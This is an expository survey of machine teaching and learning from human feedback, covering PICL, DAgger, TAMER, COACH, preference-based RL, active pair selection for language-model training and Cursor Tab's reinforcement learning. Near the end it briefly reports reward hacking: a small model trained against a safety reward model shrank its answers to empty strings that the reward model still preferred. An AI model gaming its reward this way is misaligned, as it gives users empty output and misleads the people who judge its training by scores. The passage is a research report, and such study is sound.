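Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015) describes a program in which the group applied many of these ideas. A teacher who wants a classifier for recipe pages picks at least one starting feature and runs a text search, perhaps for "preheat the oven", to find some pages that are recipes and some that are not. Once the teacher has labelled these, PICL trains a model and scores the other pages. The teacher never starts the training or adjusts its settings.

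From then on the teacher can search again or let PICL pick pages, as in active learning. PICL fills in the model's most likely label for each page, so the teacher only has to correct the wrong ones. This saves time and shows the teacher where the model is weak, but a teacher who skims will confirm the model's mistakes.

Teachers can write features as dictionaries, which are lists of related words. A dictionary of measurements might contain "tablespoon", "cup" and "gram". If the labelled recipes mention only tablespoons, the model can still recognise a recipe that uses grams, because both words count towards the same feature.

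Suppose the model mistakes a restaurant menu for a recipe. In the teaching process that Simard and colleagues propose, the teacher adds the menu to the training set with the right label, and the program retrains the model. If the model now classifies the menu correctly, the teacher looks for another error. If the model still misclassifies it, either some label is wrong or the model lacks a feature that would separate menus from recipes. The teacher could add a dictionary of words about prices and bookings, or train a small classifier for menus and use its output as a feature.

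*Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) proves the step this diagnosis depends on. The proof assumes a learner that fits its training labels whenever its features allow. If such a learner misclassifies a training example even though all the labels are correct, the features cannot express the concept, and more labels will not help.

It is harder to know when to stop. PICL sets aside some of the labelled pages to estimate the model's accuracy, but pages that a teacher found by searching are not a fair sample of the web. Simard and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates evaluation. They leave how to measure quality and how best to find errors outside the scope of their paper, and suggest that a teacher might simply pause when time runs out.

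### Few measured results

Their 2017 paper reports no experiments. The nearest thing to a test of PICL is *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014), which describes a system whose interface works in the same way. The system was designed to find rare categories. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review, collecting a thousand reviews by random sampling would mean labelling about ten million pages. ICE kept the text of 35 million pages in memory on 35 machines and could scan all the model's scores in a quarter of a second.

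Members of the team used it to build three classifiers for categories from a public web directory. The table compares these classifiers with ones trained on all of the directory's labels in the training set. Recall is the share of a category's pages that a classifier finds, measured here when 80% of the pages it flags belong to the category.

| Category | Teaching time | Labels with ICE | Recall with ICE | Recall with 330,398 labels |
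|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.9 hours | 767 | 90% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 5.4 hours | 588 | 31% | 50% |
| Video games | 2.6 hours | 406 | 43% | 82% |

Only the cooking result is impressive. Some of the dictionaries were incomplete. The teacher of the video games classifier, for instance, did not know that players call their groups "clans", so the model missed pages about them. A more serious problem for the programme is that the teachers' labels gave better results with 10,000 ordinary word features than with the dictionaries. Well-chosen labels may therefore account for more of the success than the dictionaries do.

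ICE was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its teachers had not seen the directory's labels, while the other classifier had learned from them. A teacher whose idea of mathematics differed from the directory's therefore scored lower. But the comparison included no random baseline with the same number of labels. That baseline would probably have done badly, since 406 random pages would contain about seven on video games. Active learning without dictionaries would have been a more demanding comparison.

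Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the teaching process on novices. They first watched six experienced machine teachers build a classifier. Most began with keyword searches, and all six then refined the boundary with uncertainty sampling, which the 2017 paper had criticised. The researchers turned these habits into short on-screen suggestions, such as labelling ten documents found by keyword. Then 24 novices watched 15 minutes of training videos, passed a quiz, and had 45 minutes to teach a program to recognise articles about travel, some of them with the suggestions.

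The measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged articles that were correctly flagged. The median was 0.24 for novices with suggestions, 0.22 for novices without them and 0.29 for three experts. The difference between the novice groups was not statistically significant. The novices' models were comparable to the experts', as Wall and colleagues conclude, but all the models were poor. A classifier that found a quarter of the travel articles and was right about a quarter of those it flagged would score 0.25. Wall and colleagues had not expected high quality after 45 minutes. Only about ten experts in the method were available to them, and the median comes from three, so the comparison with experts is little more than anecdotal.

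*A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) compared teaching with active learning in a small experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The task was to train a program to sort students' questions by purpose. For each question, the teacher gave a label, marked the important words and approved replacements for them, such as "submit" for "turn in", and the program used these answers to generate about 16 variations. With the same number of questions, the error rate was 4.2% lower, in relative terms, than with active learning. Teaching took four to eight times as long per question but still reduced errors the most for the time spent. Two of the paper's authors did the teaching and knew how success would be measured, which they acknowledge may have favoured their system.

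### What became of the tools

LUIS, short for Language Understanding, was one of the first Microsoft products to use these principles. Companies such as UPS used it to build chatbots that recognise what a customer wants. According to Microsoft, a developer could supply four or five examples of a question about billing, along with the important keywords. Microsoft also bought Bonsai, whose software let engineers write a "lesson plan" for an agent that learned by trial and error to control industrial equipment. Simard's team moved from the research division to a product group. In October 2020 Microsoft began to sell SharePoint Syntex, which processes business documents, as a form of machine teaching.

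The name then faded from the company's products. Microsoft Research's *Machine Teaching Group* (2015), a page last edited in August 2022, still listed a machine teaching team in the Office division, but several members, including Zhu, had become alumni. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023) cited a report that the company had laid off a team of about 100 people with links to Bonsai. Microsoft stopped accepting new LUIS projects in October 2022, directed customers to a successor, and shut LUIS down completely on March 31, 2026.

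### The smallest training set

The mathematical theory starts with a teacher who already knows the answer. In the example of the cut-off between 0 and 1, the learner needed on the order of 100 random labels to locate the cut-off among 100 points, or about seven if it chose which points to label. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is at 0.3 can show the learner the nearest point on each side, labelled 0 below and 1 above, which determines the labels of the other 98 points.

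Goldman and Kearns generalised this in 1995. Let $C$ be the set of concepts the learner considers possible. The teaching dimension of $C$ is the number of examples that an ideal teacher needs for the hardest concept in it:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min \{\, |T| : c \text{ is the only concept in } C \text{ that fits } T \,\}$$

Here $T$ is a set of correctly labelled examples and $|T|$ is its size. The teaching dimension is 2 for cut-offs among a pool of points.

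Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, consider a richer case, where a concept is a list of conditions that must all hold. With $n$ yes-or-no features, $r$ of them relevant, an ideal teacher needs $\min(r+2, n+1)$ examples. Suppose a page counts as a recipe if it has both a list of ingredients and cooking steps, and the learner also sees four irrelevant features. The teacher first shows two recipes that differ in all four irrelevant features, so the learner can rule those out. The teacher then shows a page with ingredients but no steps and a page with steps but no ingredients, both labelled "no", so the learner can tell that both conditions are necessary. Four examples are enough here, and no concept of this kind with six features needs more than seven. A standard formula for random examples gives 96, and that guarantees only a 95% chance of an error rate no higher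 than 10%. An active learner that can invent its own questions needs between 10 and 64.

The ideal teacher never needs more examples than an active learner needs questions. Suppose that an active learner has identified the concept after $k$ questions. Its questions and their answers form a set of $k$ examples that rules out every other concept, and a teacher who knew the concept could have presented the same $k$ examples at the start.

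The reverse does not hold, because the learner must choose its questions before it knows the answers. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, and 100 points allow 101 cut-offs, so some cut-offs take at least seven questions to find. The teacher avoids this limit because the positions of the two examples carry information, as do their labels.

Rare categories can make the gap much wider. Suppose there are 100 points on a circle, and a line separates the only positive point from the rest. Dasgupta found that active learning may save no labels in this case, whereas a teacher needs only three examples, the positive point and its two neighbours. But if no point is positive, even an ideal teacher has to show all 100, since any point left out could be positive. The example supports Simard's argument for letting people search for rare pages, at least when they know what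 to search for.

### Knowing the target and the learner

Zhu treats teaching as an optimisation problem, which Taneja and colleagues write as

$$\min_{D,\theta} \; \mathrm{TeachingRisk}(\theta) + \eta \cdot \mathrm{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{where } \theta = \mathrm{MachineLearning}(D)$$

$D$ is the training set, and $\theta$ is the parameters of the model that the learner builds from it. The risk measures how far that model is from the target, the cost might be the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the cost gets relative to the risk. The teacher starts with the $\theta$ they want and looks for a $D$ that produces it, which reverses ordinary machine learning, where $D$ is given and $\theta$ has to be found.

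Suppose a learner places its cut-off midway between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1, and is given the labels of the interval's ends from the start. The target cut-off is 0.3, the risk is the distance between the learner's cut-off and the target, and $\eta$ is 0.05.

| Training set | Learner's cut-off | Risk | Weighted cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
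| 0.60 labelled 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.29 labelled 0 and 0.31 labelled 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The best lesson is a single example far from the target, but it works only because the teacher knows how the learner calculates its cut-off. A learner that put its cut-off at the lowest point labelled 1 would end up at 0.6. The pair in the bottom row uses one more example but brings any learner that fits its labels to within 0.01 of the target. A teacher who knows nothing about the algorithm, as Simard recommends, has to use the longer kind of lesson.

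The theory also assumes that the teacher knows the target, which is strange for machine learning. Someone who knows that the cut-off is 0.3 can type it into a program instead of teaching it with examples. Meek and colleagues similarly point out that a teacher who could express the whole concept as one feature would not need a learning algorithm. People who label recipes can judge a page when they see it, but they don't necessarily know which pages lie closest to the boundary. Even for a teacher who knows the target exactly, finding the shortest lesson for an arbitrary concept is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, though fast methods exist for some classes of concept.

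Meek and colleagues brought the two programmes together by counting features as well as labels in the teacher's effort. They studied a rule close to the one in Simard's teaching process, under which the teacher adds a feature only when the model gets a training example wrong. Extra features can harm a nearest-neighbour classifier, because an irrelevant one can make two similar pages look far apart. A linear classifier limits this risk. Waiting for an error before adding a feature may require extra labels, but Meek and colleagues showed that the number of extra labels is bounded. Their analysis assumes an ideal teacher, and they recommend testing the rule on real teachers.

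### How well people teach

Cakmak and Thomaz compared the examples that ordinary people give with the best possible ones, using three problems for which they could calculate the optimum. People did not naturally choose the best examples, but their examples improved significantly when Cakmak and Thomaz gave them either a step-by-step strategy or a general rule of thumb. Wall and colleagues found no significant benefit from suggestions, but with 24 novices in two groups, they could have detected only a large effect. Their task was also harder to give advice about, because nobody can calculate the ideal set of articles for teaching "travel".

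Instruction may also have to correct what people believe about the learner. In one study by Ramos and colleagues, 20 people taught a learner, played by a person, to label documents as being about business, food or both. Many gave it rules, such as labelling a document "food" if certain keywords appeared more than five times. Although a document could have both labels, many looked only for evidence that belonged to one. Some rejected the word "money" as too general, though a model that combines many weak clues could have used it. The participants formed theories about how the learner worked even though the researchers had told them not to worry about that.

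A later system, described in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024), makes use of people's liking for rules. An expert labels a document, then judges rules the program extracted from it. The document gives the expert context for judging the rules, and the time for both kinds of answer counts against a fixed budget. Despite the name, this is closer to active learning than to Simard's proposal, because the program picks both the documents and the rules.

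Cakmak and Thomaz propose mixed-initiative learning, in which the teacher and the learner share the choice of examples. The teacher volunteers examples and the learner sometimes asks a question, so the learner has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. The teacher could then supply rare cases that the learner would take a long time to find, and the learner could use its questions to refine the decision boundary.

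### Prompts as lessons

Simard and colleagues saw machine teaching as a complement to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, for tasks where labelled data was scarce. Pinhanez was more pessimistic and expected a deep learning winter. Deep learning instead produced language models, which let a domain expert do much of what Simard had wanted. Someone sorting recipe pages can write down what counts as a recipe, rule out menus and add three examples, without knowing anything about algorithms. If they later decide that menus should count, they can change one sentence.

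Prompting does less well on the principles borrowed from software engineering. There seems to be no direct test of prompting against Simard's programme, but *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) judges it by a similar standard. People usually write a prompt, read a single output and revise. The paper calls this "manual overfitting", because they fit the prompt to a handful of visible inputs and never test it on others. PICL at least set some labels aside for testing. A prompt may also work only with the current model, whereas Simard wanted to be able to replace the algorithm without changing how people teach.

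The criticism also limits Simard's claim that a teacher's features are immune to overfitting. An instruction based on knowledge of recipes, such as "look for quantities", should work on new pages, but one that the author added because it happened to fix the page on the screen may not. To tell them apart, the author could label a set of pages before writing the prompt and run the prompt on all of them after every change to the wording or the model. Those labels would test the program instead of training it. The set would still need to include some insect recipes, which somebody would have to think of looking for.

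## Teaching a simulated robot by praise, correction and comparison

Unlike a classifier of recipe pages, an agent takes actions that affect which situations it faces next. A racing kart that drifts off its line has to steer from the edge of the track, where good drivers rarely go, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of what to do there. Its teacher therefore has to consider which situations it will get into as well as what it should do in them.

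### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

The plainest way to teach by demonstration is to record an expert and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation, or state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly this can go. They consider runs of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

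$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and it may lead the learner into unfamiliar states where it gets all the remaining steps wrong. On some problems the total error does grow this fast.

The guarantee is much better if the error rate $\epsilon$ holds in the states that the learner itself reaches:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

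Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the first bound. A small $u$ means the expert could soon recover from a wrong action. If the expert could not recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two bounds are then the same.

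DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' method for getting labels in those states. The expert first performs the task, and the program trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy takes control, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. The program adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy and repeats. With enough practice in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies comes within a constant of the second bound.

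Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person was the expert and the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so it had never shown how to get free. The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a wrong guess spoils only one clue to the next letter. Accuracy on that task rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

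DAgger needs no query strategy, because the learner's behaviour determines which states the expert labels. But the expert has to label all of them, which means giving the correct steering for a thousand images of a lap they did not drive.

### Praise as a value to predict

Many more people can tell whether an agent is doing well than can supply the right action. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter, for example, can still judge whether an agent is flying one well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses this in a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button.

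TAMER learns a function $\hat{H}(s, a)$ that predicts how much praise action $a$ will earn in state $s$. When the person gives feedback $h$, the program computes the error $h - \hat{H}(s, a)$ and adjusts the prediction to reduce it. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted praise. If the person does nothing, the program makes no adjustment, since the person may have stopped paying attention.

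Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many past actions led to a reward, and it chooses actions by the total reward they should eventually bring. A TAMER agent chooses actions only by the immediate praise it predicts, because the method assumes that the trainer has already considered the later consequences. Someone who scolds an agent for a careless move in Tetris does so because of the trouble it will cause later. Scolding also makes the agent explore, since the agent tries another action when the predicted praise for the first falls below that for the other.

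Knox and Stone (2008) reported in *TAMER* that a Tetris agent trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. It learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned without a trainer.

The method treats praise as a label for an action in a state, so it works best if the same action keeps earning the same praise. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, which would make the function being learned a "moving target". They recommended learning algorithms that can follow a changing target.

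### The same step, praised and scolded

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used a virtual dog to test whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. Crowd workers had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker gave feedback with a slider, whose settings included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

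Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, but on the third every dog took the alright route. The table gives the feedback on the first step of the third trip, which was the same step for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Median feedback | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

The workers with a bad dog differed significantly from the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw an improvement tended to praise a step, while people who did not tended to punish the same step in the same place. TAMER predicts only one value for each action in each state, so it cannot fit both reactions. In a real training session, this problem would develop gradually. A trainer praises a good step warmly at first and then less as the dog gets it right every time,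 and TAMER lowers its predicted value for the step as if the step had become worse.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback follows what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and following the current policy afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following the policy throughout. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the alright route 6 and the good route 10. For a dog that always takes the bad route, the alright route has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. The advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the alright route, and −4 for one that always takes the good route.

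The experiment supports this formula only in part. Under the formula, an alright dog that repeated its usual route should have got feedback near zero, and a good dog that got worse should have got the harshest feedback. But the alright dogs got feedback that was at least as harsh. The workers may have been comparing the dog with the route they wanted as well as with its past. There is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's record, but the exact form of that dependence is less certain.

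The team's own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not predict praise at all. It uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy's weights $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s, a)}{\pi(s, a)}$$

Here $\pi(s, a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves its probability unchanged. As praise fades, the policy therefore learns a good action more slowly but does not unlearn it.

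One of the researchers used both algorithms, COACH and TAMER, to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so COACH applied each button press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. The robot learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but with TAMER it learned only the three simple ones and failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

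One of TAMER's failures was a form of forgetting. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. If TAMER had come to predict a reward of 10 for staying and 6 for moving, a single reward of 1 would be lower than predicted and could pull the prediction for staying below 6.

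These robot tests are demonstrations by somebody who knew how COACH worked, so they are weak evidence of how other trainers would fare. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also found that COACH can learn a worse policy than it should under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

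### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Asking which of two things is better avoids part of this difficulty, because a trainer who has become stricter is stricter about both. For example, the chatbot voters who grew harder to please still preferred the stronger model about as often as before. Comparisons also suit tasks that need far more practice than a person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents by having people judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

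Their system runs three processes at the same time. The agent practises and improves its policy by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a neural network called the reward model. The program takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice and shows each pair to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that they can't tell. The program trains the reward model on these answers.

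The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The model therefore predicts a reward $\hat{r}$ for each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and adds these up over the clip. The probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}}$$

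This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for two options, with $\beta = 1$. If the predicted rewards add up to 5 for one clip and 3 for the other, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Only the difference counts, so sums of 105 and 103 give the same answer. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

Training adjusts the network to make the person's choices more probable. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave one clip 0.88 and the person picked it, the penalty is 0.13, but if the person picked the other clip, it is 2.13. Surprising answers therefore change the model most, which is a risk when some answers are accidental. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95, however large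 the difference in reward.

A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them after 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in a racing game learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

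The team also trained agents on tasks with a known reward, which it hid from them and used only for scoring. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each pair. On seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The agents improved on most of the games, but in one the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. When the task was to make a four-legged robot walk, human answers worked better than simulated answers based on the true reward. The instructions had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

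### Clips that divide the reward models

Christiano and colleagues used a form of query by committee to choose the clips. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

To check whether choosing by disagreement helped, the researchers replaced it with random choice, using simulated answers and averaging over several runs. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent worse. They call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the agent, much as expected error reduction does for classifiers. For example, three reward models might disagree strongly about which of two falls is clumsier, although the answer would hardly help a robot learn to run.

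The timing of the questions also mattered. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, from an untrained agent, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Ross and colleagues had found the same thing with steering. A person's judgements have to cover the states that the current policy reaches, and old clips can't show states that the agent had not yet reached, however carefully the clips are chosen.

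Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one Atari game about $25, so they saw limited value in reducing the number of labels further. Labels for language models can cost more, because a person may need minutes to compare two long answers and may have to be an expert.

### Choosing which answers people compare

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual practice as mechanical. The developer generates a few answers to each prompt, then has people label either one pair or all the pairs.

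Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest reduction in comparisons so far. They worked at Google DeepMind with a model of 9 billion parameters and matched the result of 200,000 ordinary comparisons with fewer than 20,000. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt. For every pair of answers, a reward model with 100 small variants estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other, and the program selects the pair for which these estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment expressed a positive or a negative sentiment, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The estimates varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would mean nothing.

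In the ordinary training used for comparison, all the answers came from the original model, before any feedback had changed it. The new method updates the model after every 64 comparisons, so its answers are on-policy, meaning they come from the current model. The tenfold saving therefore combines the effects of using current answers and choosing well which ones to ask about. Asghari and colleagues included the right control, a version that updates just as often but picks two of the 16 answers at random, and they conclude that both changes bring large gains. They also project that a million labels would achieve as much as a billion under ordinary training, a thousandfold saving, but this extends a curve far beyond the data. They say earlier studies of active choice reported two- to fivefold savings.

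Oh and colleagues found that choosing pairs gave no consistent gain over random pairs when both methods used current answers. In some of their tests, random pairs were clearly better. In one, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, a small model's answers beat those of its untrained version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after training on chosen ones. Oh and colleagues took the uncertainty from the language model itself, whereas Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model whose variants could disagree. The two rules also select different kinds of pairs, and it is not obvious which kind is best.

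### What makes a pair worth comparing

Two answers that are equally good give the most uncertain result, but they may be equally good because they are practically the same. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with a moderate difference in reward, drawn from a wide variety of answers, and select them by Fisher information. A simple case shows why. If the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, and two answers differ by $d$ in that feature, the information from comparing them is

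$$p(1-p)\,d^2 \quad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

This is 0 when $d = 0$, because the answers are identical. It is 0.42 when $d = 2$ but falls to 0.17 when $d = 5$, because at that point the result is almost certain in advance.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success with large differences. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and tested several rules for picking a pair. The best rules paired an answer that might be very good with one that might be very bad. Data chosen this way gave equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels that fixed rules needed, and it beat data chosen for uncertainty alone. This need not contradict Shen and colleagues, because the largest of many uncertain predictions is usually an overestimate, and a gap predicted to be large will often turn out to be moderate.

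Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large predicted gaps, but it did not bring the same benefit. All the answers in their study came from the model being trained, and several attempts by one model probably differ much less than answers from 30 models. When all the pairs are about equally informative, a program can gain little by choosing among them.

The best rule may also change as labels accumulate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares rules on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, averaging over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later, while a classical statistical design that spreads the questions widely did well early and then had trouble improving. A rule that combined the two signals consistently outperformed both. For small budgets, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) borrows chess's Swiss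 tournament format, which pairs players with similar records. Combined with a measure of expected information, this method needed substantially fewer labels than random pairing.

A program can also skip the human comparison for some prompts. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), each member of a committee of reward models votes for the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If the votes are split, the program requests an outside label. If they agree, it uses the committee's preference. The committee's labels are used to train the language model but not the committee itself, because that would make it more confident in its own mistakes. The program also discards pairs of answers that the members individually rate as almost equally likely to be preferred.

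With up to 30,000 outside labels, AERO did better than training on pairs of random answers from the current model, and slightly but consistently better than an earlier active method. Part of the gain over random answers may come from the labels AERO generates itself, which give it more pairs to train on for the same number of outside labels.

### Judges that are not people

Most of these savings are in simulated labels. In the experiments by Asghari, Melikidze, Singhal and their colleagues, a model replaced the human judge. Asghari and colleagues made theirs fairly realistic by training it on human feedback and having it choose at random in proportion to its preferences, so its choices are inconsistent when two answers are close. But it does not tire or become stricter as the answers improve. A human judge may find carefully selected pairs harder than random ones, and would then take longer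 over each or make more mistakes. Coding tools that treat users' acceptances and rejections as rewards get their judgements from real people, but give up most of the control over what is compared.

A second problem is that Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to supply the labels and to score the trained model, so some of the improvement could be skill at getting high scores from that judge. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in one run, when they trained a small model on the preferences of a reward model designed for safety. The average length of its answers to a sample of prompts fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and by step 500 every answer was empty. The reward model still preferred these answers to the original ones more than 70% of the time.

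## Cursor: training on accepted and rejected code

The experiments on choosing pairs of answers mostly used simulated judges. A popular coding tool can collect real judgements without asking for them, because programmers accept or reject its code as they work. The code editor Cursor learns from these reactions in two systems. Cursor Tab suggests small edits while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab, and in March 2026 it did the same for Composer. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

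### When a suggestion is worth showing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts the next edit. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or ignore it and keep typing. Unlike clicking a thumbs-up, pressing Tab is part of the programmer's work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (RL is reinforcement learning) that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often it should suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't tell from the code so far what the programmer will do next.

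GitHub Copilot, an older rival, handled this with a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot scored each suggestion by logistic regression on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

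$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is 0.15 at $p = 0.4$ and −0.15 at $p = 0.1$, so the model should show the suggestion in the first case but not in the second. In general, a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Training only rewards the model for following this threshold, so the model never has to state the probability itself.

Where the threshold belongs depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a formula for this:

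$$p^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time} - \text{editing time}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 3 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand would take 20 seconds and tidying up the accepted suggestion takes 8, a difference of 12, so the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. The threshold should vary by suggestion: one that takes 1 second to check and saves only 2 should have a threshold of 50%.

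### Learning from the Tab key

To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The model's suggestions vary randomly to some extent, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. In symbols,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is a suggestion or silence, $R(s, a)$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ chooses $a$. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in the weights that makes that choice more likely. The reward sets the size and direction of the change, much as a trainer's feedback does in COACH.

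An acceptance changes the model's weights three times as much as a rejection, and in the opposite direction. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion one time in four, there are three rejections for every acceptance and the effects cancel out. If they accept it one time in ten, the nine rejections outweigh the single acceptance, and the model becomes more likely to suggest nothing.

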